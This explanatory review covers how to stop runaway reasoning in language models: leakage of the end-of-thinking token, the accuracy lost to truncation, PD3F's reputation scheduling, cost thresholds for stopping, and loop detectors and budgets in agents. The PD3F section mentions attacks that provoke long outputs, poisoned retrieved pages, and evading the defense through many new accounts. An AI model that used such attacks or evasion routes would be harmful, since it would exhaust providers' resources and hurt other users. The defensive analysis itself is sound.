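Inserting the end-of-thinking token doesn't always end the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* on four open-weight models and five benchmarks, using DEER and Dynasor to choose where to insert the token. They counted how often the model generated a second end-of-thinking token during its answer, which suggests it had still been reasoning.

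Averaged over the benchmarks, this happened in 1% to 3% of runs for Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. For DeepSeek's distilled 14B model, the rate was 16% with DEER and 28% with Dynasor. For QwQ-32B, it was 34% with DEER and 23% with Dynasor. On the set of mathematics problems that Koh and colleagues examined in detail, it never happened when the 14B model ended its own reasoning, but the rate was about 40% when early exit had removed more than 90% of the reasoning.

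The text before the second token looks like ordinary reasoning. In the affected AIME runs of the 14B model with DEER, it had a median length of 4,674 tokens and contained "Wait" 22 times. The text after the second token had a median length of 463 tokens and usually no "Wait". The model tended to continue for longer when the early exit had removed more reasoning.

A model may write a longer answer after its reasoning is stopped, which can cancel most of the token savings. With DEER, the 14B model's reasoning shrank by 22%, from 4,156 tokens to 3,262, but its answers grew from 547 tokens to 1,252. The total fell by only 4%, before counting DEER's trial answers.

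Koh and colleagues suspected that the model paid too little attention to the inserted token, so they raised the token's attention scores while the model wrote its answer. They present this as a way to test the cause rather than a finished remedy. The table compares this change with simpler ones on the same traces from the 14B model.

| Change | Runs with a second token (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
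|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 1,252 | 73.3 |
| More attention to the inserted token | 3.8 | 667 | 75.1 |
| Insert the token twice | 4.4 | 761 | 73.3 |
| Add a closing phrase before the token | 0.1 | 444 | 74.6 |
| Forbid a second token | 0 | 2,189 | 69.4 |

The closing phrase is the practical choice because it needs no access to the model's attention. It brings the total saving back to 21%. Forbidding the second token makes matters worse, probably because the model keeps reasoning without a way to mark the end.

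The continued reasoning is sometimes useful. Among the 99 affected runs on MATH-500, strengthening attention lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%. In a runaway, however, the loop could continue in the answer. None of the runs in the study were selected for runaway reasoning, so we don't know how often that happens. An operator should therefore limit the answer's length and keep the repetition detector running while the model writes it.

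In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) found the same leakage when they cut traces at set fractions of their length. After early cuts on hard problems, answers were up to ten times longer than normal. In programming tasks, models continued reasoning in code comments even when the inserted text had opened the code block.

Asking the model to hurry is gentler, but on AIME and programming problems, some models responded by stopping their reasoning almost immediately and giving a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic and report accuracy losses of up to 30%.

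### The price of cutting off sound reasoning

After a false alarm, a forced answer is less accurate than the one the model would have reached. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash. (A different team developed the Reasoning Safety Monitor.) Wang, Xue and colleagues cut saved traces at fixed lengths and asked each model to answer from what remained. If a run had finished before the cutoff, they kept its original answer.

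| Multiple-choice test | Accuracy uncut (%) | Accuracy when cut at 1,500 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 88.3 | 72.9 |
| SuperGPQA (many academic fields) | 66.3 | 59.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| MedXpertQA (expert medicine) | 48.9 | 47.5 |
| MedQA (medical examinations) | 95.1 | 94.1 |

Averaged over all the tests, accuracy was 65.5% when reasoning was cut off at 500 tokens, 75.0% at 4,000 and 76.2% at 8,000, compared with 76.9% with no cutoff. A cutoff at 1,500 tokens lowered average accuracy by about 5 points. But more than half the runs had finished by then, so the loss on the runs that were cut off was more than twice as large.

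When reasoning is stopped early, guessing limits the loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions but not on competition mathematics. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that average accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 62.4% to 31.9% when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was limited to 2,048 tokens instead of about 8,000. Nearly every AIME run reached the lower limit. The limit apparently ended the output without requesting an answer, so the drop is closer to the effect of cancelling a run than of forcing an answer.

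Whether a model answers correctly after being stopped depends on how much reasoning it had left to do, as well as on the length of the trace. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models kept more than 90% of their correct answers when they answered from the first 75% of the trace. They kept about 75% with half the trace and nearly 50% with a quarter of it.

Models also differ widely in how well they perform when their output is cut short. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) limited four commercial and open-weight models to fractions of their usual output. At 30% of that output, Grok 4.1 still solved 80% to 90% of the problems, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 7% with ordinary reasoning and 47% when told to answer directly. Su and colleagues conclude that unfinished reasoning misleads models. But the limit could also have lowered scores by cutting off the answer itself,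 and the percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 problems.

Comparing finished with unfinished runs exaggerates the harm of stopping early. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports 99.0% accuracy on school word problems finished within 512 tokens and 31.8% on those cut off at that point. Part of that gap arises because harder problems take longer. Zhou and colleagues separate this effect from real changes in the answers by following the same traces over time. In all their tests, answers from traces still running improved on average, even where accuracy among unfinished traces fell as the easier problems finished and left the group.

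Stopping ordinary reasoning early can improve accuracy only slightly. Zhou and colleagues calculated that stopping each trace at its best point, chosen using the correct answers, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points on a 1.5B model and 2.5 points on a 7B model, while saving 39% of the tokens.

A different model can sometimes make better use of the unfinished trace. Wang and colleagues gave the last 1,000 tokens of the trace to Jev, a model that scores a fixed list of options without generating text. When the reasoning was stopped at 1,500 tokens, Jev reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for forced answers, and cost slightly less. Much of that accuracy came from Jev's own knowledge, since it scored 68.0% from the questions alone. Jev also needs a list of possible answers, which most user requests don't provide.

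For easy questions, the program could instead start again without reasoning. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning from 72% to 53%. The ordinary Phi-4 model scored 79% with an average of 379 tokens.

### Slowing suspicious requests down

A provider can also let suspicious requests wait while it serves other users. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combine this with a method that encourages long outputs to end. (Another team of Zhang and colleagues developed RADAR.)

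PD3F records five quantities for each request: running time, peak memory, peak processor use, input length and output length. It uses them to compute two scores. One compares the request's resource use with the average for ordinary requests, and the other measures how closely its overall pattern resembles theirs. Each user has a reputation, which rises when both scores are normal and falls sharply when both are abnormal. The server handles users with the highest reputations first, and users who have waited a long time regain some reputation.

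Reputation also sets a soft limit on output length:

limit = minimum + (reputation ÷ initial reputation) × (maximum − minimum),

where the minimum is twice the average output length. If the minimum is 1,000 tokens and the maximum 9,000, a user with half the initial reputation gets 5,000. Beyond the limit, PD3F adjusts the score of the token that ends the output, with the aim of making it more likely. The adjustment depends on the excess length and on how often the most common token has occurred since the limit. The most common token could be a comma, so this is closer to a gradual length cap than a loop detector.

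Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F against three attacks that provoke long outputs, using six open-weight models without reasoning traces. PD3F identified 98% to 100% of the attacks on average, and about 99% of the requests it flagged were attacks. Under attack, a server using PD3F usually completed more than four times as many ordinary requests per unit of time as one that handled requests in order of arrival.

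Without an attack, total processing time ranged from 20% shorter to 5% longer on five of the models, but Llama-70B took 67% longer. The paper describes normal performance as preserved, which isn't true for Llama-70B.

Reputation also works poorly against planted text. A user whose application retrieves a poisoned web page is a victim of the attack, but PD3F would lower that user's priority. New users start with the maximum length limit, so an attacker with many new accounts could avoid the restriction. Customers who pay per token save nothing by waiting unless the output also gets shorter.

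### When stopping is worth it

Let p be the probability that a flagged trace is a runaway. An operator should stop it when

p × W > (1 − p) × L,

where W is the cost of the tokens still to be wasted and L is the loss from ending good work. This is the same as requiring p to exceed L ÷ (L + W). Tokens already spent don't count towards W, but they count towards L if someone has to repeat the work.

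If a monitor flags a chat answer after 2,000 tokens, with a cap of 32,000 and a price of $25 per million tokens, running to the cap would cost another $0.75. Stopping on a false alarm would cost $0.15, which includes $0.05 to repeat the first 2,000 tokens and an assumed $0.10 for the user's annoyance. Stopping therefore costs less on average when the probability of a real runaway is above 0.15 ÷ (0.75 + 0.15), or about 17%.

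For a research task that has used 400,000 tokens and has 200,000 left, letting a runaway continue would waste another $5. Stopping good work would cost $10 in repeated tokens and, say, $50 in delay, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of a runaway is above 60 ÷ 65, or 92%. If that chance is 30%, the operator should stop the chat answer but let the research continue.

If the system pauses and saves the research, and the only loss is $2 worth of delay while the user replies, the threshold falls to 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. A 30% chance is then just enough to justify pausing to ask.

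The threshold rises as tokens get cheaper. At $1 per million tokens, the runaway chat answer would waste only $0.03, but the user's annoyance would count as much as before, so the threshold would rise to 77%.

The probability p has to account for how rare runaways are. In the earlier example with one runaway per 1,000 requests, only 9% of alarms were correct. That is below the 17% threshold, so even the chat answer should continue. If one request in 100 runs away, half the alarms are correct, and stopping the chat answer is the better choice.

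To decide whether to force an answer, Zhou and colleagues compare the chance that the current answer is right with the chance that the final answer will be right, minus the cost of continuing. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, a forced answer would be right 60% of the time, and healthy reasoning would end correctly 90% of the time. If the reasoning has a 50% chance of being a runaway, and runaways produce no answer, continuing would succeed only 45% of the time. Forcing an answer is then better even if tokens are free.

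If p is 5%, continuing gives an 85.5% chance, a gain worth about $0.26. If healthy reasoning needs another 4,000 tokens, the expected cost is about $0.13, so the model should continue.

### Loops and spending limits in agents

An agent can keep calling tools indefinitely even when each reasoning trace is short. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call with the same arguments and the same result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simpler check that ignores the result, so it would also flag an agent that reruns the same tests after each edit, even if fewer tests fail each time.

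OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the documentation for an agent framework, describes a general detector that is off by default and a narrower one that is usually on. The narrower one starts after the agent has condensed its history to free up space. By default, it ends the run after three identical tool calls with identical results. OpenClaw's *Loop detection* adds that it never ends the run while the results are changing. But an agent that checks a slow job and receives "still running" three times could trigger it.

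Some systems try a milder response before stopping the run. *Module loop_guard* documents a coding agent's loop detector that first sends the model a message to reconsider its approach, then stops the run only if it detects a loop again. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a simple rule to find possible loops and then asks a language model to judge them. The judge receives a summary that includes the last 24 actions and is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.

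False alarms are a reason to be cautious about stopping a run. In *How to disable loop detection?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that one ended a run with an error. The agent was playing a puzzle game from ARC-AGI-3, where repeating a move can be legitimate.

Spending limits catch runaway generation that loop detectors miss, but an operator may have to switch them on. According to *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's agent toolkit can limit the number of tool-use turns and the total cost, including subagents, but neither limit is on by default. Spending can overshoot the limit because a request already under way may finish. In a test for LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short*, a request with a $0.01 limit cost $0.08.

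Systems also differ in what happens at the limit. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes hosted agents that pause, keep their history and files, and resume when the customer raises the limit. Docker's agent offers to continue when it reaches its iteration limit, but it ends the run when it reaches its budget, and the user has to edit the configuration to allow more spending.

A limit also has to cover the outermost loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that limiting an inner agent's turns doesn't limit how many times an outer program can call it. If the inner limit is 20 turns per call and an evaluator rejects the result 100 times, the agent can use 2,000 turns.

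Stopping between tool calls can leave a task half done. In Anthropic's example, an agent runs failing tests, reads the relevant files, and then edits the code and tests it again. A limit of two turns would stop it before the edit, so the user would pay for the diagnosis without getting the repair. A stop between the edit and the final test would leave the user with an untested change.

Actions outside the computer are riskier to interrupt. If a program stops while a payment is in progress, it may have no record of whether the payment went through, and a retry could pay twice. It is safer to stop after recording the tool's result. Anthropic's hosted sessions allow this. After the budget runs out, they still accept results from tools already in use but reject new instructions.

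*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that a stopped agent save its state and report what it has finished, why it couldn't continue, and what the user can do next. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends requiring human approval before any irreversible action, since a runaway agent may do several consequential things before anyone notices.
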